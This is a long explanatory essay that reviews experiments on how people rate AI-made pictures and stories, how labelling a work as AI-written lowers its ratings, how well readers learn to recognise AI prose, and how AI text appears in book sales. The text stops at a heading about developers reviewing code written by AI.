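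Ionela Bara of ETH Zurich describes three experiments, each with 100 people, in Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*. In the first, people judged AI pictures in the style of the Spanish Impressionist Joaquín Sorolla. Half of them first read a short explanation of how an image generator learns from a large set of existing art and its descriptions, including artists' names. These people found the pictures no less attractive but less morally acceptable, especially when someone stood to gain money or acclaim from them.

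In the second experiment, people were told that some of the pictures had been exhibited, sold or praised. This did not make the pictures more acceptable to people who had learned how AI made them. The third used a rapid sorting task to look for automatic associations between AI art and words such as "good" and "bad", and found no strong bias against either AI or human art.

Bara concludes that people learn moral resistance to AI art over time. The experiments support the idea that information can produce this resistance, but they did not track anyone over time. Participants answered soon after reading the explanation, so it may have briefly drawn their attention to ethics without having a lasting effect on their views.

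Still, the results show why liking is an incomplete measure of people's standards. If exposure brings this kind of knowledge, an art buyer might find AI pictures as beautiful as ever but become less willing to buy them, because she now requires more than beauty.

### Giving humans the credit

Outside experiments, pictures often lack a reliable label, so people have to guess whether a human or AI made them. Their guesses are closely related to what they like. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were AI-made. The test also asked for their favorite picture, and 9,152 people both named one and judged who had made it.

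People thought their favorite was human-made 76.6% of the time. Other people thought so of the same pictures only 54.6% of the time. To check that this wasn't just because some people say "human" more often, or some pictures look more human, Chen and colleagues fitted the model

judged human = β × favorite + respondent's general tendency + picture's general appearance

where "favorite" is 1 for a person's favorite picture and 0 for the rest. They estimated β at 22.1 percentage points. It was almost the same for AI-made favorites (21.8) and human-made ones (22.4), so people were not simply recognizing good human art.

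People may guess that a person made a picture because it moves them, or they may enjoy it more because they think a person made it. If the second explanation is right, the link between liking and guessing should be stronger among people who dislike AI art. It was 24.8 points among those most hostile to AI art and 16.6 among those most favorable. But the link was substantial in both groups, which suggests that dislike of AI is not the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues stress that they can't separate the two explanations with their data. They found a similar link in an experiment where people rated poems before guessing who had written them.

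This pattern could prevent people from learning that they like AI art. Of the people most hostile to it, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favorite in the test, and 80% of that group thought a human had made it.

A rough calculation suggests how much this could distort someone's opinion. Suppose a viewer sees 100 AI pictures and 100 human ones, without labels, and loves 20 of each. In the test, people judged 68% of their AI-made favorites and 87% of their human-made favorites to be human. For all pictures, the figures were 42% and 63%. If the viewer guesses at the first pair of rates for pictures she loves and at the second pair for the rest, the results are as follows:

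| | Pictures she credits to humans | Pictures she credits to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Loved | 31 | 9 |
| Not loved | 84 | 76 |
| Share loved | 27% | 11% |

A viewer who loves AI and human pictures equally often would still conclude, from her own guesses about who made them, that humans make lovable pictures more than twice as often as AI does. Seeing more unlabeled pictures would make her surer of this. The exact figures mean little, because the calculation assumes that she guesses the origin of every picture she loves as test-takers did for their single favorite, and the test-takers were readers of one blog. But she would make this error even without holding AI to a stricter standard, and it persists because nobody tells her who made the pictures.

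### One picture and the whole class

Even a large mere-exposure effect would be weak evidence that people were growing more accepting of AI art. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy of Art and Aesthetics* describes a similar point about art in general from the philosopher Bence Nanay, who argues that mere-exposure experiments show a change in preference for the particular artwork people saw, not for other works of the same kind.

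The usual experimental design can't detect a wider change, because it compares repeated pictures with new ones in the same people:

liking for a repeated AI picture = starting level + effect of seeing that picture + effect of seeing AI pictures

liking for a new AI picture = starting level + effect of seeing AI pictures

Subtracting the result for new pictures from the result for repeated ones leaves only the effect of having seen a particular picture before. If Smith's participants had come to like all AI art much more or much less during the experiment, the difference would still have been about zero.

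Detecting a change in how people judge AI pictures in general requires a comparison group that has not seen the AI pictures in the experiment. Malecki and colleagues had such a group, but showed the other participants only a single picture. A better experiment would show one group many AI pictures over several weeks and another group human-made pictures, then ask both groups to rate pictures that neither had seen. The AI pictures would need clear labels throughout, or viewers might credit the best of them to humans.

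## Stories labelled as written by AI

Researchers can measure how much an AI label lowers readers' judgments of a story by giving everyone the same story and changing only the stated author. If they repeated the test years later with the same stories, better AI writing could not explain a change in the label's effect.

Nobody seems to have repeated a test in exactly this way, but Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran sixteen related experiments, one after another, with 27,491 participants. ChatGPT wrote nearly all the texts. In the first experiment, 1,342 Americans each read one of six poems about impermanence, regret or memory. Some read that ChatGPT had written the poem, and the rest read that "a poet" had. Later experiments mostly used short prose and credited the human version to "a participant in a prior study", a less flattering description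 than "a poet".

Labelling stories as written by AI lowered their ratings by a small but consistent amount. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, puts the average drop at 0.24 standard deviations and reports a significant drop in 14 of the 16 experiments. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* gives the drop as 6.2%.

Appeal depended much more on the story than on the label. The final experiment used five prize-winning stories by human writers. Crediting them to AI lowered their appeal by 0.39 points, while the most and least appealing stories differed by about 2.6 points.

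### Attempts to remove the penalty

Raj and colleagues first varied the writing, because they thought readers might object more to AI writing that seemed distinctly human. They compared first-person with third-person narration, poems with prose, and emotional topics with neutral ones. None of these made a consistent difference. In one experiment, the AI label lowered enjoyment by 0.38 points for stories about people and not at all for stories about aliens, but a second experiment, with 3,510 readers, found no reliable difference in enjoyment between the two kinds of story.

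The researchers then tried changing what readers thought about the task or the author. The table shows average appeal ratings from three experiments in the paper's *Online Appendix*.

| Situation | Human label | AI label | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers judge objective quality | 5.79 | 5.34 | 0.45 |
| Readers judge artistry | 5.68 | 5.28 | 0.40 |
| Readers first see an article on AI's emotional abilities | 5.51 | 5.08 | 0.43 |
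| Readers first see an article on AI's cognitive abilities | 5.56 | 5.08 | 0.48 |
| Readers see no article first | 5.58 | 5.37 | 0.21 |
| Author has no personal details | 5.87 | 5.53 | 0.34 |
| Author has a name, a gender and a picture | 5.90 | 5.47 | 0.43 |

No difference in penalty within an experiment was statistically significant. Raj and colleagues described the AI in human terms in five experiments. This made the penalty about half a point larger in one experiment but had no such effect in the other four.

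Readers also rated stories no higher when a person was credited alongside AI than when AI was credited alone. In one experiment, a story credited to a person scored 5.70, one credited to AI scored 5.40, and one credited to a person using AI as a tool scored 5.22. With the prize-winning stories, the penalty for collaboration was 0.39 points, the same as for AI alone.

This result makes the penalty harder to track over time. As more writers use AI, readers may suspect that stories with a human byline are partly AI-written. Ratings of human-labelled stories would then fall, and the measured penalty would shrink even if nobody's opinion of AI writing had improved.

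### Authenticity and effort

Raj and colleagues think readers mark AI stories down because they seem less authentic. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a label into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of label on authenticity × effect of authenticity on rating)

In one experiment with 2,753 readers, the AI label lowered the perceived authenticity of third-person stories by 0.44 points. Each point of authenticity was associated with 0.55 more points of enjoyment, so the drop in authenticity corresponds to a loss of 0.24 points of enjoyment, which is the label's whole penalty. *The authenticity penalty* reports that, across the eight experiments that measured authenticity, it accounted for 0.292 points of a total penalty of 0.327.

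In the same experiment, the AI label lowered perceived effort by 1.23 points, and each additional point of perceived effort was associated with 0.44 more points of enjoyment. The drop in perceived effort alone implies a loss of 0.54 points of enjoyment, more than twice the actual penalty. The label therefore had a positive direct effect. Among readers who thought a story had taken the same effort, those who believed AI had written it enjoyed it about 0.30 points more.

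But these analyses can't establish what causes the penalty, because Raj and colleagues didn't manipulate authenticity or effort separately from the label. A reader who dislikes a story for some other reason may also call it inauthentic. In some experiments, other measures explained the penalty about as well, including how much readers liked the author and how well they thought the author understood human feelings. Raj and colleagues favor authenticity because it explained the penalty most consistently.

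A reader who values contact with another person's experience can reasonably enjoy a story less after learning that no person wrote it. Giving the same words a lower score for quality is harder to defend, particularly when readers are asked to rate objective quality and coherence.

### What fifteen months can show

In *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) quotes an interview in which Raj says the penalty lasted over "a roughly two-year period of data collection". According to the appendix, the experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024, or 15 months. ChatGPT had been public for less than four months when they began, so readers probably had much more experience of AI by the end.

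Raj and colleagues conclude that the penalty persisted. Their appendix has no estimate of a trend by date, but its averages allow a rough check. The last nine experiments all measured appeal in the same way and included a plain comparison between an AI author and a human one. The penalties, in the order the experiments ran, were 0.30, 0.15, 0.34, 0.28, 0.50, 0.44, 0.41, 0.32 and 0.36 points, with no sign of a decline. However, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.2 points or more, and the stories changed between experiments, so these results could easily hide a gradual fall of a quarter.

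The penalty for the AI label may even have grown at first. In March 2023, Raj, Berg and Seamans reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* that the label had no meaningful effect on short stories and lowered ratings only for emotional first-person poems. They withdrew the paper in June 2024 because its findings no longer matched their newer data. In the appendix, they suggest that reactions may have changed once the novelty of ChatGPT wore off. But they also used a different kind of writing and a better model in the later experiments, so novelty is only one possible explanation.

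Even a constant penalty would not show that exposure has no effect on readers. Each experiment measured a separate sample at one moment, and most people rated only one text. Some readers could have become more lenient while others became stricter. The samples also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and Dolan notes that its users tend to be fairly tech-savvy. They may have got used to AI earlier than most people.

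Comparing readers with different amounts of AI experience gives more direct evidence. Raj and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with AI tools, and found no consistent relationship between familiarity and the penalty. This counts against the idea that the penalty soon disappears once people use AI, although people who choose to use AI may differ from others in other ways. The appendix doesn't give the penalty separately for light and heavy users. If about half the participants were heavy users, pooling all sixteen experiments should be enough to detect a difference in the penalty between the groups as small as 0.07 standard deviations. The data are public, so other researchers could run this test. Researchers could also show the original stories to new readers, which would be the best available check on whether the penalty has changed.

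### A study that found no reliable penalty

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, appear to contradict these findings. They used two cheerful stories of about 200 words, both written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each reader saw one story, credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or to "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing", or with no author named. The table shows results for the 254 readers who passed the checks.

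| Author shown | Average rating (1–7) | Typical guess at writing time |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| AI | 4.52 | 6 minutes |
| None | 4.37 | 75 minutes |

The differences in ratings could easily be due to chance, unlike the differences in assumed effort. Readers who thought a story had taken longer to write tended to enjoy it more, including those who knew the author was an AI.

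The large difference in assumed effort had little effect on ratings, perhaps because the AI label also helped the stories in some other way. For instance, readers may have been impressed that an AI could write them. In Todasco and Cesare's mediation analysis of one of the two stories, the label lowered enjoyment by about 1.0 point through assumed effort and raised it directly by about 1.1. But enjoying a story may also lead people to guess that it took longer to write, in which case the analysis overstates the importance of effort.

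The simplest explanation for the disagreement with Raj and colleagues is sample size. In Todasco and Cesare's study, the gap between the human and AI labels was 0.20 points, or about 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly −0.17 to 0.45 standard deviations). That interval includes the 0.24 penalty that Raj and colleagues found. A study with about 80 readers per label has only a one-in-three chance of detecting a penalty that small, and would need about 270 per label for an 80% chance. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that they could not reliably detect small effects. Their result is evidence against a large penalty in short fiction, but not against one of 0.24.

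Several other differences between the studies could also matter:

- **Unnoticed labels.** Of the 300 people recruited, 43 could not correctly recall what the label had told them about the author. Todasco and Cesare excluded them, so they can't explain the missing penalty in the main results. But if 14% of readers outside a laboratory overlook a label, an average penalty of 0.24 would shrink to about 0.21.
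- **The comparison.** The AI-labelled stories scored slightly below those by "J. Taylor" but slightly above those with no author. A researcher who had compared only the last two would have seen a small bonus for AI.
- **The text.** For one story, enjoyment was 0.56 points lower under the AI label than under the human one. For the other, it was 0.09 points higher. This difference between the stories could be chance, but a study with only two texts depends heavily on which two it uses.
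- **Readers' attitudes.** People who viewed AI more favorably were much more willing to recommend AI-labelled stories. The published figures imply a penalty of about 1.1 points among readers whose attitude was one standard deviation below average, and none among those one standard deviation above.

Exposure could therefore shrink or increase the penalty for stories labelled as AI-written, depending on whether experience makes people like AI more or less. Developers' views of AI tools worsened between 2023 and 2025 even as many more of them used the tools, so greater use doesn't guarantee a warmer attitude.

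### Choosing between two texts

Other experiments have asked readers to choose between a human text and a different AI text. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) took its human texts from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. GPT-4 retold the incident in 30 of those styles, including science fiction. The judges, 556 people and 13 AI models, decided which of two passages better matched the intended style.

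| Labels | People choosing the AI text | AI judges choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI text. Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI judges' choices by 34.3 points.

These percentages look very different from Raj and colleagues' ratings, but a simple model puts them on a similar scale. Suppose a judge forms a noisy impression of each passage and picks the better one, and an AI label lowers the impression by δ. Swapping the labels then changes the difference between the passages by 2δ. If the noise in each impression has standard deviation σ,

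δ/σ = (z(share with swapped labels) − z(share with correct labels)) / √2

For people, this gives (0.29 + 0.06)/√2, or about 0.25, which is close to the 0.24 in Raj and colleagues' experiments. Some of the agreement may be luck, because the two standard deviations don't measure quite the same thing. For the AI judges, the figure is 0.63.

Haverals and Martin collected their data between April and June 2025, about a year after Raj and colleagues finished. A preference for human authorship therefore still existed, but the comparison can't show whether it had grown or shrunk. The human label also named Queneau, a celebrated author, so some of the preference may reflect his prestige. Haverals and Martin tested neutral labels and found a similar bias, but only with the AI judges.

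In their written explanations, the AI judges often praised a feature when they thought a human had written the passage and criticized the same feature when they thought an AI had. For example, they praised the heavy phonetic spelling in the human Cockney passage as authentic when the labels were correct, but one called the passage "nearly incomprehensible" when the labels were swapped. The human judges didn't explain their choices, so it is unclear whether people reason in the same way. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned the bias from human culture during training. If so, a judge can acquire it without any bad experience of AI writing.

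The preference for human authors can be too weak to decide a choice. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025), 846 people chose between human and AI answers to popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow. They preferred the AI answers, and people who knew the source still did, though by less, despite the rest of the paper's title, "Until They Know It's AI". Knowing the source multiplied the odds of choosing the human answer by about 1.12, which would raise a 40% share to about 43%.

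Even that shift is uncertain, because the analysis grouped its standard errors by gender, which gives too few groups for a reliable estimate. A basic calculation from the 3,206 choices gives a margin of error larger than the effect. The AI answers were also longer than the human ones on average, and people may have chosen them partly for their detail.

Readers may also express a preference for human writing without acting on it. Abel, an economist at Bowdoin College, gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI and asked how much they would pay, or work, to finish it. They rated the AI-labelled story lower, but spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work just as much. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more. Raj and colleagues offered readers another story if they gave up a ten-cent bonus, and the label made no detectable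 difference to how many accepted. These two results give little sign that readers demand more of an AI-labelled story before spending time or money on it.

### Why the penalty may last in fiction

Over two decades of experiments on many kinds of AI, people's responses to AI became much less negative relative to their responses to humans, and after 2020 people judged AI and humans equally competent. This trend is compatible with readers continuing to rate stories lower when they are labelled as AI-written, if those ratings depend on different beliefs from the ones behind the trend.

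Suppose half of all experiments concern tasks where people care only about competence, such as forecasting, and the other half concern creative work. If the penalty for the first half falls from 0.40 to zero while the penalty for creative work stays at 0.24, the overall average falls from 0.32 to 0.12. Someone who saw only the average could conclude that people had grown used to AI in general, even though the penalty for stories had not changed.

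Someone who has read fifty good AI stories has evidence of competence and reason to expect the next one to be good, just as a reviewer learns from a run of faultless code. But the stories give her no evidence that a person lived through or meant what they describe. If that is what she finds missing, reading more good AI stories won't provide it.

Some of Raj and colleagues' results support this distinction. *The authenticity penalty* reports that the articles about AI's abilities changed how capable readers thought AI was, but the penalty remained. Prize-winning stories were also penalized, which shows that excellent writing doesn't remove the penalty. Still, reading one article is a weak substitute for years of reading, and neither experiment tested how beliefs about authenticity change with experience.

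Those beliefs could change for reasons unrelated to quality. Readers who write with AI themselves might learn that a good story can take many hours of prompting and revision, and start to see the result as a person's work. Readers who see a lot of careless AI writing might instead conclude that AI stories take little work. The assumed writing time for an AI story is only about six minutes, so it has plenty of room to rise.

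## Readers who learn to recognise AI writing

Most AI prose reaches readers without a label, so their opinion of AI writing can affect how they judge a text only if they suspect that AI wrote it. Someone who gets better at recognising AI prose may start rejecting more of it even if her standards haven't risen. But most people don't seem to learn to recognise it just by reading.

### Most readers do little better than guessing

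*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, puts their accuracy at 50–52%, about the same as chance. Participants took contractions and first-person pronouns as signs of a human author, but these were poor clues.

Professional readers do only slightly better. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists studies of lecturers, clinicians and peer reviewers, most of whom performed close to chance. In one study, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from six families of language models and found that people could not reliably identify the AI texts, regardless of model size.

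### The readers who could tell

Some people are far better than others at recognising AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to read nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. The 300 articles were split into five batches of 60. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times*, and language models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. For each article, the readers decided whether a human or AI had written it, rated their confidence and explained their decision. They received no training and never learned which answers were wrong.

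Four of the nine readers either didn't use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. On the first batch, they labelled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI, a d′ of about 0.1. The other five, who often used language models for writing or editing, labelled 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones as AI, a d′ of about 3.3. Yet the first group was almost as confident as the second, at 4.0 compared with 4.4 on a five-point scale.

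Only the five frequent users judged the remaining batches, which included paraphrased text and articles from o1-pro, a new OpenAI model at the time. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid the five for lists of the clues they used, then told o1-pro to write articles that would fool a reader looking for those clues. The table shows the percentage of AI articles that the frequent users caught, with averages calculated from their individual results.

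| Source of AI articles | Average reader | Weakest reader | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 87% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 17% | 97% |
| o1-pro, disguised | 74% | 0% | 100% |

The majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, an AI article that was labelled human. Voting worked well partly because the readers looked for different things. One noticed that AI articles kept quoting people with the same names (63% of the GPT-4o articles included an Emily or a Sarah), while another checked whether quotations sounded natural.

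The five readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, citing words such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, and originality in 24%. The less experienced readers also looked at vocabulary, but they suspected any fancy word, whereas the frequent users knew which words AI overused. The less experienced readers also expected humans to write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse was true.

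Such knowledge can fail. The reader who did worst on the o1-pro articles had caught 87–100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but took o1-pro's contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, much as the general readers did in the earlier experiments. Another reader, who had never used Claude, caught only 80% of its articles and mistook 30% of the human articles in that batch for AI writing. Three others who had never used Claude still caught nearly all of its articles.

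### Did using AI teach them?

The study by Russell and colleagues does not prove that using AI made readers better at recognising AI writing. They began with five readers of varied backgrounds, one of whom edited AI text daily and got almost everything right. They then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to that reader's. All four did well, so the background predicted accuracy well. But they had chosen to use AI for writing, and they may already have been unusually attentive to prose. Anyone who edits for a living has also practised noticing odd phrasing, whether or not they use AI.

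Training experiments avoid this problem by assigning practice at random. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each passage about 100 words long. GPT-4o had written one passage in each pair, and participants had to pick out the human one. Half the participants learned the right answer after each pair, and the rest saw their results only at the end.

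People who got immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't, and only the feedback group improved over the trials. According to the published estimate, that group's odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial. Centering this estimate on the group's average accuracy gives a rise from roughly 55% correct at the start to 74% at the end.

Feedback also corrected false confidence. Without it, people did worse than chance when they were most certain, and they tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one. When the human passage was in fact more readable, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times higher in the group without feedback, but only 3.4 times higher in the group with it. The untrained readers were partly judging quality and using it to guess who wrote the text, much as people credit humans with their favorite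 pictures.

These results suggest that people need to see text they know is AI-written to learn to recognise it. People who draft emails with a chatbot know which sentences it wrote, but people who only come across AI prose online aren't told what wrote it. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) notes that more exposure to mixed human and AI content online doesn't improve detection, and may even make AI text seem more human.

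This explanation doesn't fit well with Milička and colleagues' finding that how often participants said they used AI had no detectable relationship with their accuracy in either group. But the question covered use of any kind, and people who use AI for translation or homework may not study its style. The passages were also much shorter than Russell and colleagues' articles, so they contained fewer clues. In an earlier test of GPT-3 by Clark and colleagues, which Dibia cites, training raised accuracy to only about 55%, but participants received brief instruction beforehand rather than repeated feedback.

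It is unclear how well frequent users would recognise text from current models. The models in Russell and colleagues' study are about two years old, and the more recent *Can Humans Tell?* did not look separately at people who write with AI every day.

### Noticing more AI prose without demanding more

Suppose an editor rejects 60% of the submissions she thinks are AI-written and 30% of those she thinks are human. At first she detects AI writing about as well as the inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study, but later she does as well as the frequent users.

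| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts she thinks are AI | 57% | 93% |
| Human texts she thinks are AI | 52% | 3% |
| AI texts she rejects | 47% | 58% |
| Human texts she rejects | 46% | 31% |

Her approval of AI work falls by about 11 percentage points and her approval of human work rises by about 15, a relative shift of roughly −25 points. These changes occur because she has become better at recognising which texts are AI-written. She treats a text that she believes is AI-written exactly as she did before, but anyone who saw only her decisions would conclude that she had become much stricter about AI writing.

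Explicit labels can separate the two explanations, because readers no longer have to detect AI writing themselves. If the editor had become stricter, she would also reject more texts labelled as AI-written. In the experiments with labelled stories, readers' familiarity with AI tools was not consistently related to the AI label penalty. Together with the detection studies, this suggests that experience can make readers better at noticing AI prose without making them harsher toward it, but no study has measured both in the same people.

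Readers can also become more suspicious without becoming more skilled. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) measures people's ability to tell AI content from human content separately from their bias toward one answer, and its participants leaned toward "human". In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy improved over the first 15–20 items but fell after about 30, as people began to answer "fake" by default. Readers who do this will catch more AI prose but also accuse more human writers. But the study's 1,054 participants averaged only about two judgments each, so the later decline must come from the few who kept going.

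A third possibility is that readers tire of AI's habits, as people tire of pictures they have seen too often. Someone who has read "testament" in a hundred conclusions may find it dull in the next one, even if a human wrote it. Her boredom needn't mean that her standard has changed.

### The Replicant Effect

Distrust of AI writing can depend on whether readers think human writing is also present. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate the trustworthiness of Airbnb hosts from their profiles, all written by humans. In the first experiment, one group believed the hosts had written their own profiles, and another believed an AI system had written all of them. Ratings in both groups averaged 66.6 out of 100.

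When participants in two further experiments believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, they distrusted hosts whose profiles carried an AI label or seemed to them AI-written. Jakesch and colleagues named this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. None of the profiles was AI-written, but different participants tended to suspect the same ones, so they seem to have shared ideas about what AI writing looks like. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) cites later studies that found the effect in chats, online dating and email.

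The effect may occur because using AI reveals something about a host only if other hosts write for themselves. If everyone on a site uses AI, a guest has no reason to think that a particular host was lazy or had something to hide. Distrust could therefore rise as AI writing becomes common and fall again if it becomes nearly universal, even if readers' standards for trusting a host stay the same.

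But readers often don't consider whether AI wrote something unless prompted. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, had 647 Americans imagine receiving an email and give their impression of the sender. Some participants were told that the sender had written it, some that AI had, and some that it could have been either. The rest were told nothing about its origin.

People thought much less of senders who they knew had used AI. But people who were told nothing judged senders almost exactly as if the senders had written the emails themselves, even though 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Using AI therefore does not automatically make people suspect others of using it. In *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, Molnar describes a later version with over 1,300 participants, which again found that people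 thought less of senders when they knew AI had written the message.

Zhu and Molnar use a simple formula for what a rational reader would think of a message of unknown origin:

impression = (1 − p) × impression if human + p × impression if AI

Suppose a reader would rate a sender 70 if she knew a human had written the message and 50 if she knew AI had. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI wrote it, she should give a rating of 68. At 50%, she should give 60. If she can't tell which messages are AI-written, growing suspicion lowers her ratings of AI and human messages by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. Human writers then get lower ratings because other people use AI.

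Researchers also disagree about how much AI labels affect trust. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a larger experiment that included AI-written misinformation. In that experiment, labelling content as AI-generated did not significantly change how accurate or credible people found it.

### Suspicion in book reviews

Amazon reviews show what readers say without being asked about AI. Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestselling books in eight categories and used a language model to score how strongly each review suggested that AI had written the book. A study author also scored 50 of the reviews by hand and agreed with the model on 49.

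Overall, 38 reviews (4.4%) expressed suspicion of AI authorship. The rate was highest for books about generative AI, at 35.1%, followed by gardening books, at 5.7%. But the 35.1% comes from only 37 reviews, and the 13 suspicious ones were all about the same three books, so it is weak evidence about books on generative AI in general. The sample also favored harsh reviews that other shoppers had found helpful, so 4.4% is not the share of all readers who were suspicious.

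Two of the 38 reviews turned out not to mention AI authorship. The other 36 gave the following as their main evidence:

| Evidence | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Prose style | 8 |
| None | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as odd images | 4 |
| An author who may not exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's other work | 1 |

Some of these accusations were specific, and several reviewers made them independently. For example, one gardening guide had photographs of the wrong plants and an author reviewers could not trace. Other reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Two accused books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Reviewers also sometimes treated poor grammar as a sign of AI, whereas Russell and colleagues' most accurate readers looked for unusually good grammar.

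The subject of a book seems to affect whether readers blame AI for its faults. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% of those for books in the three AI-related categories also suspected AI, compared with 4.4% of those for nontechnical books. Reading about chatbots may bring that explanation to mind, but books about AI may also be more likely to contain AI text, in which case the extra suspicion would be justified.

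Dibia collected all the reviews between February 28 and March 7, 2026, so the study can't show whether suspicion is growing. Sorting the reviews by posting date would not solve this, because the sample contains only books that were bestsellers in 2026, and mostly reviews that shoppers' votes had kept prominent. Collecting reviews again later would help, but any change in the overall rate would be hard to interpret. If it doubled to 8.8%, there might be twice as many AI-written books, readers might have become better at spotting them, or "AI-generated" might have become a more popular insult. Researchers would need to know which books contained AI text to tell these explanations apart.

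### AI fiction without a label

Novels containing AI text can sell well when buyers are not told about it. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran the AI detector Pangram on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. None disclosed whether it contained AI text. Pangram had matched the accuracy of the majority vote in Russell and colleagues' study.

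Books in which more than a quarter of the text appeared to be AI-written made up 20% of titles but only 12.1% of sales around their launch. Books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of titles and 71.7% of sales. The average book with substantial AI text sold about 53% as many copies as the average book with none detected. Buyers saw no AI label, so the gap is not simply a penalty for being labelled. The books with substantial AI text may have been worse, or their authors may have had fewer loyal readers. Some buyers may also have recognised AI prose in the preview.

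The share of sales going to books with substantial AI text rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. This could have happened without readers growing more tolerant of AI fiction, because the number of such books also rose steeply, and readers who don't know that a novel contains AI text apply their usual standard for novels. Books without AI text still earned more per book, though their lead shrank as their earnings fell. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this mainly to the number of new books competing for readers. They suggest that the lack of disclosure may help AI books sell, but they have no data to test this.

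### Cues that go out of date

What readers learn about AI prose may soon be out of date. Mezeklieva (2026) reports in *Machine Speech, Human Speech* that the frequency of "delve", a word that ChatGPT overused, rose by more than 1,500% in major scholarly databases between 2022 and 2024. Once people began to treat the word as a sign of AI, its use declined, while less notorious words that ChatGPT also overused, such as "significant", kept spreading. Some writers say they have also given up em dashes to avoid suspicion. Language models learn from human writing, so later models could pick up these new habits.

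Mezeklieva simulated this contest in an experiment. Each participant edited a news article to make it seem more human, and the next participant had to improve on the result, as if a language model had already learned the previous person's tricks. Participants kept finding changes they thought made the text seem more human, but the vocabulary became steadily less varied. They judged their own success, so the experiment doesn't show that other readers would have noticed the difference.

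In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot, and about half of them were warned that an AI detector would scan their work. When 251 judges compared pieces from the two groups, they picked the warned writer's piece as the human one 54% of the time. But the two groups' pieces had no measurable differences in style, and most writers in both groups had copied the chatbot's text almost word for word. Tabach's statistical test also treated the judges' 1,999 choices as independent, although they concerned only 41 texts, so a few unusual pieces could have produced the result.

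If both writers and models keep changing, a reader has to keep updating her knowledge of AI prose. Someone who learned in 2024 to watch for "delve" could now miss AI texts that avoid it. She could also wrongly accuse people who picked the word up from AI, since Mezeklieva cites evidence that words ChatGPT uses often have spread into unscripted speech. Because of these errors, her d′ could fall even as she reads more AI prose.

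## Developers reviewing code written by AI

Software developers can usually tell when a coding agent wrote the code they are reviewing, because many agents submit their work through recognisable accounts, whereas readers often have to guess whether AI wrote a text. Developers on public projects also leave a dated record of each decision. Researchers can therefore follow how the same people judge AI work over months, using real decisions instead of a laboratory task.

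Developers usually propose a change to a shared program by submitting a pull request, which others can review before someone merges it into the project. On GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, a reviewer can approve the pull request, request changes, or comment without giving a verdict. Reviewers look for faults, but Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team. Reviewing demands concentration, and AI agents can now produce code faster than people can read it.

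### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

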